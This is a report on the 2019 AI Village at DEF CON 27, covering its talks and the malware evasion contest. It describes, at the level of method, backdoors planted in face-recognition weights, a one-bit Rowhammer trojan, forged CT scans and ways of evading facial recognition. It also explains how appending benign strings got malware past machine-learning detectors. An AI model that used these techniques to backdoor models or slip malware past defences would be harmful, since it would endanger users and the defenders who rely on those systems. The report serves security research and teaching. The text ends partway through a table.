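# The AI Village at DEF CON 27 (2019): talks on machine-learning security and the malware evasion contest

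## The second AI Village: organizers, programme and audience

DEF CON is an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Its 27th edition ran from 8 to 11 August 2019 in four hotels, with general admission at $300, according to the *DEF CON 27* entry in InfoconDB, a database of security conferences. Besides the main talks, the convention has "villages", volunteer-run areas that each cover one subject and have their own talks and activities. DEF CON's online forum has had sections for villages on lockpicking, car hacking, voting machines, ham radio and more than twenty other subjects.

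The AI Village, which covers artificial intelligence and its security, held its second edition from Friday 9 to Sunday 11 August 2019. The programme included talks, a panel, demonstrations and a hacking game, and a contest to get malware past machine-learning detectors opened on the first day. The village's archive page (AI Village, 2019) dates the event to 1 August. That date is a placeholder, since 1 August 2019 was a Thursday, the programme begins on a Friday, and the archive also dates the 2018 edition to 1 August.

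### Classifiers and how attackers fool them

Most of the technical sessions concerned classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, such as malicious and benign files. To build a malware classifier, developers collect files whose class they already know, turn each file into numbers (its size, the system functions it calls, how random its bytes look) and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's parameters until it classifies most of those files correctly. The model then gives each new file a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a file counts as malware.

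A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. The false-positive rate is the number of benign files wrongly flagged divided by the total number of benign files. Even a low rate can make a detector useless, because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 benign files and 100 malicious ones, and its detector catches all the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 1,100 alarms, of which 1,000 are false. At a rate of 0.1%, it raises 200 alarms, of which 100 are false. Pranshu Bajpai of Michigan State University spoke at the first village. His abstract in the online programme (AI Village, 2018) describes a system that monitored some 300,000 campus devices and raised about one false alarm a week, compared with one true detection a day.

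In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a trained classifier give the wrong answer by changing its input, not the classifier itself. The changed input is called an adversarial example. With photographs, the attacker usually shifts pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Sven Cattell, the village's founder, wrote in his 2018 abstract that most such techniques were useless in the real world because they need exact control over the pixels that reach the system. He preferred adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that someone can stick on an object. With malware, the attacker cannot change bytes at will, because the altered program still has to run and do its damage.

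The difficulty of evasion depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's code and parameters and can calculate which change to the input will move the score furthest in the desired direction. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, so they have to submit variants one after another and keep those that lower the score. This takes more patience, but it is closer to the situation of an outsider attacking a commercial product.

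A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it fail in a way the attacker has chosen while it otherwise works normally. Raphael Norwitz had shown the 2018 audience malware that overwrote a neural network's parameters in the memory of a running Windows 7 computer. According to his abstract, this is attractive because a network with altered parameters keeps running and gives different answers, whereas a program whose instructions are altered at random will usually crash.

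Static detection means judging a file from its contents without running it. The alternative is to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine where software records its behaviour. Static detection is quick and can stop a program before it does anything, but a file's contents do not always reveal its purpose. Mark Mager argued in 2018 that ransomware detectors relying on static analysis alone missed some malicious processes, and he built a classifier for ransom notes instead. The most important files here are Portable Executable (PE) files, the format used for Windows programs.

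### Founders and organizers

On its current leadership page, AI Village credits Cattell, who has a doctorate in algebraic topology and moved into machine learning, with founding the village in 2018 and running it since. The speaker biography for *Don't Red-Team AI Like a Chump* (Herbert-Voss, 2019), a talk on DEF CON's main programme that August, describes Ariel Herbert-Voss, then a doctoral student at Harvard, as a co-founder and co-organizer. In the recording of AI Village's 2018 session, *Opening Remarks*, a man who gives his name as Clarence introduces himself and Cattell as the two co-chairs. The group had by then registered as a non-profit in California.

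Clarence told the room that about 50 people had submitted talks for that first edition and that the organizers had turned away some 25 for lack of time. The published programme had 21 presentations, one workshop, three exhibits and two panels. There was also a capture-the-flag game (a contest in which players solve security puzzles for points) with about 50 questions, which Clarence believed was the first for machine learning. Most of the talks were about detecting malware, phishing, attacks on websites or odd network traffic. A smaller group looked at the attacker's side. Ivan Torroledo's team, for instance, trained a model on the habits of two real phishing operators and reported that it raised the success rate of one operator's attacks from 0.69% to 20.9% and the other's from 4.91% to 36.28%. Forged video had no talk of its own, but it came up as an example of abuse in the abstract for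 a panel on offensive machine learning.

Two people opened the 2019 edition, as recorded in AI Village's *Opening Remarks* from that year. One, who goes by Delta Zero, chaired the call for papers and so was in charge of choosing talks. The same handle appears among the 2018 organizers, also without a full name. The other, "Anita", jokes that she is the village's "cat wrangler" and says this is her first year with it. She is almost certainly Anita Nikolich, a research scientist at the University of Illinois. A speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, *Anita Nikolich*, lists her as co-organizer of the village, and a Techstars biography, also titled *Anita Nikolich*, lists her as co-leader. She was also on an AI Village roundtable two years later (AI Village, 2021). Volunteers in blue shirts handled the videos, demonstrations and logistics.

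### The schedule of 9 to 11 August

According to an announcement on the convention's forum (Dark Tangent, in *AI Village at DEF CON 27*), the organizers wanted the 2019 village to offer workshops on applying AI to security, presentations on the "perversion and defense" of AI systems, and panels on privacy and transparency. They reasoned that AI had strengthened malware detection and network monitoring but had also given attackers new ways in, and that jargon kept the public from understanding either development.

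AI Village's online timetable has 25 entries. Excluding the opening remarks and two evening slots called "AI Unwind", it lists 22 sessions, totalling 13 and a quarter hours. Eleven were on Friday, eight on Saturday and three on Sunday morning. Grouped by the subjects in their titles, they divide as follows.

| Kind of session | Number | Minutes | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using machine learning for security | 8 | 315 | Malware detection (two talks), malicious extensions, network defence, behavioural checks at log-in, noisy training data, data analysis in Python, a buyer's guide to AI products |
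| Attacking or protecting models | 5 | 165 | Backdoors in image classifiers, face recognition, reinforcement learning, securing the clusters that run models, security competitions |
| Forged media | 6 | 210 | Misinformation keynote, synthesized video, disinformation, deepfakes and markets, deepfake panel, tampered medical scans |
| Privacy and governance | 3 | 105 | Privacy in machine learning, lessons from airline regulation, automated lip-reading |

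A few of these sessions could be classified differently. The talk on medical scans described an attack as much as a forgery, and moving it would leave five sessions on forged media and six on attacks. Lip-reading is counted under privacy because such a tool can expose what people said when they thought nobody could hear them. Under any of these classifications, the main change from 2018 was that forged media went from a passing mention to about a quarter of the programme, including the keynote and the only panel. Sessions on using machine learning for defence were still the largest group.

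Most of the time went to the second aim and to lectures on the subject of the first. The promised panel on privacy and transparency became one on deepfakes. The timetable labels no session a workshop, whereas the 2018 programme had a two-hour workshop on network traffic. Two titles suggest practical teaching: Lauren Putvin's 45 minutes on exploratory data analysis "in Python", and a half-hour tutorial on hacking face recognition by Richard Harang and Ethan Rudd. It is unknown whether anyone in the audience followed along on a computer.

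The capture-the-flag game is the only hands-on activity with a clear description. According to Dark Tangent's forum notice, *AI Village CTF at DEF CON 27*, players could defend by detecting spam and malware, or attack the spam filter, the antivirus software or "the AI itself". There were problems for beginners and experts. The organizers ran the game on remote servers and opened it only during the village's hours. The notice includes no scoring rules or list of winners.

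### The false video of Tom Perez

The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, gave the session that drew the press. Its chief security officer, Bob Lord, had joined from the technology industry when the committee rebuilt its defences after the 2016 hack. The fullest account is O'Sullivan's (2019) CNN report, *The Democratic Party deepfaked its own chairman to highlight 2020 concerns*.

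On the Friday, the presenters showed the audience a deepfake of the DNC's chair, Tom Perez. A deepfake is a recording made with AI that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The presenters said that Perez had meant to attend but could not make it and would join over Skype, and the video then showed him apologizing for his absence. With Lord's cooperation, AI specialists had altered Perez's facial expressions to fit the apology. The voice was an ordinary recording of Lord.

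CNN reported that people who worked in Washington might have noticed the voice, but that the audience largely appeared not to. When the presenters explained the trick, people clapped. Katherine Charlet and Danielle Citron gave a similar account a month later in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes* (2019), writing that the hackers "largely failed to realize that anything was amiss". Both accounts rest on impressions, since nobody polled the room and some people may have had doubts and kept quiet. The staging probably mattered as much as the software, because guests often appear by video call and viewers tolerate flaws in a Skype picture. The demonstration shows only that a fake presented with a plausible excuse can fool a technically skilled audience that has no reason to look for one.

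This was very probably the "Misinformation Keynote", which the organizers had scheduled for 10.15 on Friday morning with the speaker still to be announced. The archive entry for the recording, AI Village's *Misinformation Keynote*, does not name a speaker, but Handelman (2020) attributes it to Lord in *DEF CON 27, Artificial Intelligence Village*, a series of posts that republished the village's videos. However, the opening remarks end with a handover to "Phil" rather than to Lord. Phil may have been there to introduce the session, which would fit a performance that needed someone to explain Perez's absence.

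Lord told CNN that he wanted to warn people about what could happen in the 2020 election. But if people learn that any video may be fake, they may stop believing real ones. Some observers had called this prospect an "information apocalypse", and a political party that makes a fake video of its own chairman could be contributing to it. Lord's defence was that people need to know about deepfakes to look out for them. That is a fair reason to show the video to this audience, which learned the truth within the session. It is less convincing for the much larger public that only read about the stunt, and learned that videos can be faked but not how to recognise a fake.

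Other critics thought the danger itself was overblown. As of August 2019 no deepfake was known to have interfered in politics, though the security company Symantec had just described fraudsters who stole hundreds of thousands of dollars from a firm by imitating its chief executive's voice. In the week after the convention, Axios' *Codebook* (2019) reported the views of sceptics. Camille François of Graphika, a firm that analyses disinformation, said that well-funded campaigns stole or repurposed existing divisive material because fabrication was inefficient. Darren Linvill of Clemson University expected deepfakes to be "less of a problem than funny memes". Matt Price of ZeroFOX, which had just started selling a deepfake detection service, said that software could still spot the fakes, but conceded that it could not screen every video on a site the size of YouTube.

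Charlet and Citron accepted that detection was fairly easy for the moment but thought this irrelevant, because people react to what they see before anyone checks it, and a fake released the night before an election leaves no time for a correction to spread. They advised campaigns to prepare by naming a response team, making contacts at the platforms and keeping original footage at hand. The Perez video is relevant to their argument because it worked before anyone checked it. It doesn't help settle François's question of whether a propagandist would find such a fake worth the trouble, since the party had specialists on hand and its own chairman's consent.

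Other sessions also covered forged media. Straight after the keynote, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist, spoke on the rise of synthesized media, and on Saturday Anna Skelton discussed deepfakes as a means of manipulating markets. Handelman posted recordings of both talks, so both went ahead. Rand Waltzman also spoke. The timetable lists his talk as "Multimedia Disinformation", with a joke about needing a doctor, but the video that Handelman republished is titled "Disinformation: Its The Thought That Counts", so he apparently changed the subject or at least the title. The organizers scheduled Citron, a law professor at Boston University, for a Saturday afternoon panel with the journalist Samantha Cole and the researchers Rumman Chowdhury and Brit Paris. The recording, AI Village's *Deep Fakes Panel*, runs over 55 minutes, though the slot was 45. The archive's automatic index of the recording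 includes watermarking, metadata, verification, platforms and law, which suggests that the panel discussed remedies.

### How many people came

There is no attendance figure for the village in the opening remarks, the timetable or the press reports, and the capture-the-flag notice was published before anyone had played, so it could not include a count of players. *DEF CON 27* (2019), a report by AusPayNet, an Australian payments industry body that sent a member of staff, puts attendance at the whole convention at around 30,000. Those visitors were spread over dozens of rooms in several hotels, so the figure does not show how many came to the village. CNN reported that several members of Congress and dozens of congressional staff were expected at DEF CON, but it is not known which of them watched the Perez video.

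The best evidence of attendance is indirect. In 2018 the village's room had a capacity limit, and Clarence asked people who had stayed for two or three talks to give up their places if a queue formed. There was no long queue at the time. A year later Anita spoke of people who would "drift in and out" during the day, and asked them for ideas to make the village bigger. If people came and went like this, even a careful count at the door would not show how many heard any one talk.

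## Talks on attacking and defending models, 9 to 11 August 2019

The village's talks on attacks differed mainly in whether they let the attacker touch the input, the model or the machines around it. Herbert-Voss, one of the village's co-founders, argued on DEF CON's main programme on the Friday morning that the popular attacks on AI targeted the algorithm and ignored the system it was deployed in. Her main examples were facial detection and self-driving cars. She advised red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to target the data pipeline instead, the chain of steps that carries data to the model. She had been milder at the 2018 village, calling adversarial examples important but not the only thing to worry about.

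### Facial recognition

Her criticism best fits the tutorial by Richard Harang and Ethan Rudd, data scientists at the security company Sophos. They began by explaining how facial recognition differs from ordinary image classification. An ordinary classifier learns a fixed list of classes, so it matches even a stranger's picture to somebody on the list. Adding a person requires retraining the network. These limits make it useless to an operator who wants to find a few people among thousands of strangers.

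Harang and Rudd explained in *Hacking Facial Recognition Systems* that working systems therefore use two models. The first finds the face in a picture, crops it and turns it to a standard position. The second converts the face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people apart. To register someone, the operator stores their embedding, without retraining either model. To identify a new face, the system looks for the nearest stored embedding. The developers don't need names for the training pictures, but they do need several pictures of each person, which they can take from social media or video.

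This design changes what an attacker can do. Harang and Rudd warned that some published attacks on "facial recognition" work against fixed-list models. They also listed the attacker's options by level of access.

| What the attacker can do | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Influence the training | Poisoning the training data |
| Copy the models | White-box attacks, prepared offline |
| Query the system repeatedly and see scores | Black-box attacks |
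| Register new faces with names | Poisoning the register |
| Register new faces without names | Overloading the system |
| Read data passing between the two models | Hiding a face from the first model |
| Change data passing between the two models | Attacking the cropped face alone |

Someone who walks past a camera has none of this access. They don't know whether a system is analysing their picture or how it works, and they never learn whether their disguise succeeded. Harang and Rudd called this the most realistic scenario.

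Their own tests assumed more about what an attacker could do. In the white-box test they used the model's gradients, which show how strongly each pixel affects the result, to find a small change that would spoil the match. This was quick and easy, but they changed the cropped face after the first model had run, a stage that an outsider can rarely reach. For the black-box test they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random variations of a picture, keeps the most successful and varies those again. They ran it on the cropped face and then on the whole pipeline. The algorithm needs a great many queries with almost identical pictures, which they expected somebody to notice.

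They also checked informally whether a published attack transfers to a model it was not designed for. The attack, from the paper *Accessorize to a Crime*, used printed glasses designed to fool an older network with a short list of people. Harang copied the faces out of the PDF and tried them on a newer embedding model with 432 other registered faces, then on the public demonstration of Amazon's Rekognition service. The speakers called this test "anecdotal". A few pictures copied from a PDF could not settle the question, whatever the result, because copying may damage a delicate pattern.

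They concluded that reliable evasion was still very difficult and that the best method to date was to hide your face. Four days after the village closed, Harang (2019), in *Facial recognition roundup*, pointed to new work by Yuezun Li, Siwei Lyu and others that already challenged part of this conclusion. It attacked the face-finding stage, which Harang had wanted to do for the talk but "couldn't quite figure out". Five years later, Harriet Farlow told the village how she had bypassed a casino's facial recognition, surveillance and game monitoring, according to her abstract in AI Village's *2024 talks* (2024). The 2019 tutorial had no such test on a working installation, though one casino doesn't show that evasion is reliable.

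Harang accepted Herbert-Voss's criticism. When he posted his slides, Harang (2019), in *BSides/AI Village slide decks*, referred readers to her talk on attacking entire systems and added, "I am, arguably, red-teaming like a chump". He was a little hard on himself, because the slides do include an attack on the pipeline. An intruder who can overwrite the stored embeddings doesn't need an adversarial example, and the slides describe tampering with embeddings, where possible, as "direct and extremely powerful".

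The tutorial came with a notebook, a web page of runnable code with a pre-trained system, which anyone with a Google account could use. In its abstract, Sophos also promised a workshop in the evening session, where participants could examine the parts of a recognition system, build simple white-box attacks and try a live system. Rudd also ran a demonstration there, where visitors could see, in Harang's words, "how poorly a pretty high-end facial recognition system" judged age, gender and whether someone was wearing glasses. Harang published no error rates, and guessing someone's age is a different task from matching their face, so the demonstration is weak evidence about identification.

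### Backdoors in a network's weights

Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame assumed an attacker who had already broken in. *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (Dumford and Scheirer, 2018) compares the method to a rootkit, hidden software that lets an intruder keep privileged access to a computer. The intruder alters the weights of a face-recognition network, the numbers it learned in training, and later stands undisguised in front of the camera and claims to be a particular registered user. The altered network accepts the claim and treats everyone else much as before. The attack needs no access to the training data and no doctored image, so defences against adversarial examples do not apply.

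Dumford and Scheirer found their backdoors by trial and error. Their program adds random amounts to a small, randomly chosen share of the weights in one layer and tests the result on a set of images. After a number of tries, it keeps the version that most often misidentifies the attacker as the target, provided accuracy on everyone else has fallen by less than 1.5 percentage points. It then repeats the process with other weights.

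Dumford and Scheirer first tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 standing for legitimate users and 5 to 9 for strangers. They had some success with every digit and layer they tried, and accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point. The main test used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained on a public collection of faces. With 500 people registered, the unaltered system was right 88.7% of the time. They chose 150 pairs of impostor and target. For 38% of the pairs, they found a network that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time while its accuracy on other inputs stayed within 1.5 points of the original. For 15% of the pairs, the impostor was accepted at least 40% of the time, and for a few networks the rate reached 75%.

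The search failed for most pairs, even by the looser standard. These results don't support the researchers' confidence that they could "always find" settings that work for any pair. However, they searched only one layer with one group of settings, because a couple of hundred tries took 12 to 18 hours, and a real intruder could search for longer. The small loss of accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the system is wrong more than one time in ten, which makes errors caused by a backdoor harder to notice.

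The obvious defence is to compute a fingerprint (a hash) of the model file from time to time and compare it with a known good one. Dumford and Scheirer listed ways this can fail. Some networks change their stored weights in normal use, so their fingerprints never match. An intruder with enough control of the operating system can also make the check read a clean copy of the file. Dumford and Scheirer left reliable detection as an open problem.

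Attacks on weights have since come to require far fewer changes. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), which a team from George Mason University presented at the USENIX Security conference, introduced OneFlip, a backdoor that needs only one bit changed. It uses Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets repeated access to one row of memory flip bits in neighbouring rows. Earlier attacks of this type had to flip several bits at once, which is very hard in practice, and mostly worked on models with weights stored at reduced precision. On four image datasets, OneFlip succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and reduced accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.06%. These rates are not directly comparable with Scheirer's, because OneFlip works only when the input contains a trigger pattern, while his impostor needed no trigger.

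Qiang Zeng, who led the team, concluded in the paper that "the practical risk remains low", since the attacker must have the model's weights and run code on the same physical machine. But he told SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* that the risk was high for an attacker with moderate resources, because companies publish or sell their models and cloud customers share hardware. The weights of any openly released model are now easy to get, but whether an attacker can share the victim's machine still depends on where the victim runs the model.

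### Forged signs of disease in CT scans

Yisroel Mirsky's talk was the closest to what Herbert-Voss recommended. In it, an attacker uses their own model to forge medical images on their way from the scanner to the doctor. The targets are the people who read the images and any software that helps them. AI Village's recording of the talk is titled *Automated Injection and Removal of Medical Evidence in CT and MRI Scans*. Mirsky wrote a paper on the research with colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and a hospital in Israel.

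*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. The software cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, blanks its centre and has a network fill the gap to suit the surrounding tissue. A network trained on cubes with large nodules always fills in something that looks like cancer, while another trained on cubes with tiny benign nodules fills in healthy-looking tissue. Because the process is automatic, malware could alter a scan inside a hospital before anyone looks at it. *CT-GAN* suggests motives from insurance fraud to driving a political candidate out of a race.

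Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each first read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The software had added cancers to 30 of the scans and removed tumours from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, half of them with cancer. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They judged that a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

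Those counts come from the paper's table of results by patient. The percentages in its text differ slightly, with 99% for added cancers and 94% for removed ones in the introduction, and 99.2% and 95.8% in the results section. The paper also states that the tampering completely fooled a prize-winning cancer-screening model, but its table shows that the model still detected cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours had been removed from the scans. These discrepancies don't change the main finding, though 90% is the safer figure for removals.

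The radiologists then learned about the attack and looked for forgeries in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 60% for added cancers and 87% for removed ones according to the paper's introduction, or to 70% and 90% according to its results section. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) repeats the introduction's figures. In both versions, the warning helped against fake tumours but hardly at all against missing ones, which is plausible, since a doctor can examine a suspicious lump but has no reason to examine healthy-looking tissue. The warned radiologists also mistook some genuine scans for forgeries.

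The second trial used five scans of each kind, too few to give precise rates. Mirsky and colleagues argued that more radiologists would probably not change the results, because the three had agreed so closely, but that agreement is not evidence about doctors with 20 years of practice. One radiologist correctly identified all ten scans into which the researchers had simply pasted a real tumour, and Mirsky and colleagues contrasted this with CT-GAN, "which succeeds nearly every time". The contrast somewhat overstates CT-GAN's advantage, because that radiologist knew to look for fakes. The fair comparison is with the 60% or 70% from the second trial.

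The team also tested whether an attacker could access the scans. With a hospital's permission, they hid a small device on the connection between a CT scanner and the network and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The hospital's system sent images internally without effective encryption. The software's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that encrypting this traffic was not common practice. A scanner can sign each image digitally so that any later change can be detected, and the standard file format allows for this, but the team had never seen a hospital use the feature. Encryption and signatures would work against forgeries of any quality. This supports Herbert-Voss's view, because neither the weakness nor the best remedy has much to do with machine learning.

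### Privacy and reinforcement learning

Jason Mancuso spoke on the Saturday about "Machine Learning's Privacy Problem", and Handelman later republished the recording. SE Radio's *Episode 395 Katharine Jarmul on Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) outlines the subject as it stood around that time. Jarmul discussed attacks that extract information from a model or re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Her remedies included federated learning, in which the data stay on their owners' machines, and computing on encrypted data. In *Privacy Attacks on AI/DL Systems*, Jarmul (2026) still taught that large networks memorize some training examples, especially rare ones.

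It is uncertain whether Vahid Behzadan gave his talk "Faults in our Pi Stars" in 2019. It was the last item on that year's timetable, but the same title is on the AI Village schedule for 2020. The known recording, AI Village's *Faults in our Pi Stars*, belongs to a series of 374 videos, whereas the 2019 series has 335, so it is probably from 2020. Behzadan had already used nearly the same title for a paper, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018). The subject is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The resulting plan is called its policy and is usually written π. Doctored inputs can also fool such policies. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a 2017 experiment in which one altered pixel reliably made a program lose at the video game Pong. A later Black Hat talk on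 backdoors, *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), warned that users often download these programs or pay others to train them, and assume that they are harmless.

### Training a malware detector on additional tasks

Rudd presented the main defensive result in his first DEF CON talk, Sophos' *Loss Is More Improving Malware Detectors by Learning Additional Tasks*. Malware detectors usually learn from one label per file, malicious or benign. According to the abstract, this seems a poor way to learn from a human analyst's point of view, because people also learn from descriptions of what a file is and does. Security companies already buy such descriptions in feeds that collect many antivirus vendors' verdicts on each file, but developers normally reduce these verdicts to a single label and discard the rest.

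Rudd, Ducau and colleagues (2019), in *ALOHA*, kept the rest. They counted a file as benign if at most one vendor flagged it and as malicious if five or more did. Their network had to predict this label and also how many vendors had flagged the file, what each of nine selected vendors had decided, and which of 11 descriptions, such as "ransomware" or "adware", applied. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The team added up the losses for all the tasks, with the main one at full weight and each extra one at a tenth:

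L = L_main + 0.1 × (L_count + L_vendors + L_descriptions)

The developers can remove the extra outputs after training, so the detector that customers run is no larger than before, and nothing else in the product has to change.

The team trained on about 8.8 million Windows PE files and tested on 7.4 million that first appeared at least a month later, so the network could not train on files from the test period. The table shows averages over five training runs.

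| False-positive rate | Malware caught, one task | Malware caught, all tasks | Reduction in missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 53.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69.2% | 80.6% | 37.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86.4% | 92.2% | 42.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 96.5% | 97.2% | 20.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.28% | 99.34% | 8.3% |

The gain was largest at low false-positive rates, where it is most useful. At the strictest setting, the ordinary detector missed 573 of every 1,000 malicious files and the new one missed 265. The new detector's results also varied less between training runs.

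Extra tasks might help by restricting the network, whatever their content. To rule this out, the team added tasks that provided no new information, such as predicting an essentially random label or a second copy of the main one. Detection did not improve, and Rudd concluded that the network was learning from the additional information in the real tasks. This is convincing, but some of the gain may come from predicting vendors better, because their verdicts supply both the extra tasks and the definition of malware. The descriptions are less closely tied to the number of verdicts, and with those alone the detector still caught 67.7% at the strictest setting, which suggests that predicting vendors better does not explain the whole gain.

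The test was easier than real use in two respects. In the AI Village talk *Loss Is More! Improving Malware Detectors by Learning Additional Tasks*, Rudd said the team had left out the doubtful cases, files flagged by two to four vendors. The malware also came from an ordinary feed, and Rudd reported no test on files altered to evade this particular detector.

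## The malware evasion contest, August to October 2019

The Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition opened at the village on 9 August 2019. Contestants had to alter 50 pieces of malware to get them past three machine-learning models while keeping them functional.

### Origin and sponsors

The idea for the contest came from Hyrum Anderson, chief scientist at the security company Endgame. Zoltan Balazs, chief technology officer of the testing company MRG Effitas, describes how it began in the company's *Machine learning evasion contest*. Anderson approached him in late October 2018, after Balazs had given a talk at a meeting on how to test antivirus products fairly. They agreed that Endgame would supply the models, that Balazs would host the malware and build a submission website, and that they would look for samples together. They also needed to check that an altered program still behaved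 like the original, so Balazs turned to VMRay, which makes sandboxes. In March 2019 they chose DEF CON 27 for the launch.

Anderson presented the contest at the village, and Handelman later republished the session as "Competitions In Infosec Machine Learning". Three days after the launch, Clark (2019) passed the invitation on to readers of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research.

Anderson had already tried to automate this kind of attack. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained to choose changes to a malicious file that were supposed to leave it working, seeing only the detector's verdict. The training helped little. According to the summary in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018), random changes got past the detector 13% of the time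 and the trained program's choices 16%. Anderson and his colleagues also could not guarantee that the altered files still worked. In the contest, people made the changes instead, and a sandbox tested whether the files still worked.

Endgame sold a static malware detector based on machine learning, so it was offering a prize for defeating its own kind of product. In the contest announcement, now online as Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* because Endgame joined Elastic that October, Endgame argued that secrecy does not make a detector secure and that defenders benefit when capable people find and publish evasions. In the press release from Endgame (2019), Anderson said he hoped to attract researchers with experience fooling image classifiers, and Balazs said that very little research existed on evading machine-learning detectors. The contest was also good publicity at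 low risk, since its models were not the one Endgame sold.

That summer, security researchers had got malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial detector that relies on machine learning. According to ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*, they appended text strings from gaming software to malicious files, and the detector then missed even well-known ransomware such as WannaCry. Endgame said the contest was unrelated to this bypass. The dates support this, because Anderson and Balazs had agreed on the idea for the contest the previous autumn. However, the same trick also worked on the contest's models.

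### The rules

The contest was white-box, meaning anyone could download the three models with their code and parameters and test files at home as often as they liked. For each of the 50 samples, a contestant scored one point for every model that judged the altered version benign, for a maximum of 150. Points counted only if the altered file still worked. VMRay's sandbox ran each submission to check that it produced the same indicators of compromise as the original, which are traces of an attack such as the files a program creates or the addresses it contacts. Submissions could be no larger than 5 MB. The first contestant to reach the highest score would win an Nvidia Titan RTX, a graphics card popular for training neural networks, if they published their method.

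The contest had three models, the number named in Endgame's announcement, although its press release mentions two. The contest's code repository, Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contains three models, and the maximum score of 150 points requires all three. Two of them have the same structure, so Endgame may have counted them as one in the press release.

The task was harder than fooling an image classifier, because the altered program still had to run, and its bytes are instructions, addresses and other codes. All changes to a byte's value are also equally large, as Fleshman and colleagues pointed out, so an attacker cannot simply follow the model's gradients in small steps as they would with an image.

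The task was also harder than a malware author's in one respect, because contestants had only the finished programs, some of which earlier attackers had compressed or disguised. Endgame acknowledged that real attackers more often change the source code or the way they compile it.

### How the three models reach a verdict

MalConv is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. It converts each byte into a list of eight numbers, then passes filters along the file. Each filter responds to certain short patterns, and the network keeps only its strongest response anywhere in the file. A final stage weighs these responses to produce a score. A pattern in useless data at the end of a file can therefore affect the score as much as one in the program's working code.

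Non-negative MalConv has the same structure, but its developers do not allow any weight to fall below zero. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this as a defence against attackers who add harmless content to malware. They explained it with a simple classifier that calls a file malicious when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ |b|

Each x records whether the file has a certain feature, each w is the weight of that feature, and |b| is the threshold. If no weight is negative, adding a feature can never lower the total. Features can therefore count only as evidence of malice, and the model classifies a file as benign when there is too little of it.

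In their test on 1,000 malicious files, adding content got 95.4% of them past ordinary MalConv but only 0.6% past the non-negative version. The non-negative version was less accurate on unaltered files, at 89.4% compared with 94.1%, mostly because it missed more malware.

The EMBER model uses features extracted from the file rather than its raw bytes. These include the file's size, its header information, the system functions it imports and statistics on its text strings. The model passes these features through a long series of decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests and raises or lowers the score slightly, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Endgame trained all three models on files from the 2018 edition of EMBER, a public dataset covering about a million Windows programs.

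### Why non-negative weights failed

Contestants got all 50 samples past the non-negative model, many of them with the kind of added content it was supposed to resist. Fleshman and his co-workers had already found one weakness. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value, and because malicious files in the training data tended to be smaller, the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Added data replaces some of the padding and so removes a little of that evidence. But this explained only the 0.6% of files that got through in their test.

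The more likely cause is the way Endgame built the output. The defence needs a single score for malice. The contest's version had two scores, one for malicious (m) and one for benign (g), and turned them into a probability with a function called softmax:

P(malicious) = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵍ) = 1 / (1 + eᵍ⁻ᵐ)

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A file with m = 3 and g = 1 has a probability of 88%. If added content raises m to 3.5 and g to 5, the probability falls to 18%, even though neither score fell. Fleshman and colleagues had warned about this a year before the contest, citing a proof that a non-negative network with a softmax output is equivalent to one without the restriction.

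*Shallow Security* (Oliveira, Grégio and colleagues, 2019), by a team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil and the University of Waikato in New Zealand, reports results that fit this explanation. Random data appended to malware had little effect on the non-negative model, while text strings from benign programs had a large one. If lost padding were the main problem, random data should have worked about as well. Benign content evidently lowered the model's malware score, which cannot happen in a correctly built non-negative model. The contest result is therefore weak evidence against the original defence, although *Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) cites three studies that found non-negative MalConv vulnerable to appended data.

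### False positives

Endgame said none of the models was fit for production. It had adjusted their thresholds until each detected all 50 original samples. At those thresholds, the EMBER model wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of benign files, while both neural networks flagged more than half.

Two contestants measured the rates themselves. Jakub Debski, chief product officer of the antivirus company ESET, used the programs installed on his own computer, and the Brazilian team used a fresh copy of Windows.

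| Measured by | Benign files | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | EMBER model |
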